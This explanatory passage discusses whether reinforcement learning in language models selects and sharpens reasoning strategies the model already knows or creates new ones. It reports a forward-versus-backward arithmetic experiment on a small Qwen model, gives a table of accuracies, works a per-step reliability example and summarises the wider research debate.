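Experiments published by late 2026 mostly support the view that reinforcement learning selects strategies the model already has and makes them more reliable. There is less evidence that it creates new ones. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of selection, using experiments that controlled which strategies a small model knew.

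One experiment used arithmetic problems in a number system with 11 elements and scrambled labels, so that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct could not rely on familiar sums. Half the problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. The other half gave the result and the operations and asked for the starting number. A solver can handle either kind by working forward through the operations or backward from the end, but the unsuitable strategy leads to a harder calculation.

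The team fine-tuned three versions of the model on 2,048 examples with two to five operations. Depending on the version, the examples showed only forward reasoning, only backward reasoning, or a random choice between them. The team then used reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine operations, rewarding correct answers.

| Strategies in the demonstrations | Accuracy after SFT, 2–5 operations | Accuracy after reinforcement learning, 6–9 operations |
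|---|---|---|
| Forward only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backward only | About 80% | About 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | About 80% | At least 95% |

The three versions scored about equally well after SFT, and these scores again predicted poorly how the models would do after reinforcement learning. The version that had seen both strategies picked one at random, so it often picked the wrong one. Reinforcement learning quickly taught it to match the strategy to the problem. The other two versions had each seen only one strategy, and reinforcement learning never led them to discover the other, although it would have earned them more reward.

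Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning helped the model make fewer mistakes in carrying out a correctly chosen strategy, but only when the training problems were harder than the demonstrations. They suggest that selection among strategies the model already knows may also explain reports of models that suddenly begin to check their own work. When 90% of the problems suited forward reasoning, the share of forward solutions rose to match. An observer would have seen one style of reasoning take over, although the model already knew it.

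Whether better execution counts as a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so a researcher who samples it 1,000 times will probably conclude that it can't solve the problem. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new steps.

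The wider debate, which Hou and colleagues summarize, has the same ambiguity. One team found that reinforcement learning made models more reliable but didn't extend the set of mathematics and programming problems they could solve when given many attempts. Another replied that models can reach correct answers through bad reasoning, and that reinforcement learning does extend the set when only attempts with sound reasoning count. A third found that trained models could recombine skills they had learned but remained weak on problems that required a different kind of approach.

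Training length may explain some of these disagreements. Hou and colleagues also cite work in which prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies inaccessible to the original model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a much smaller model than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and for at most 1,000 steps, a tenth as many. Their result is good evidence that demonstrations of several strategies save a lot of searching, but weaker evidence that a large model would never find a missing strategy, even in millions of attempts.
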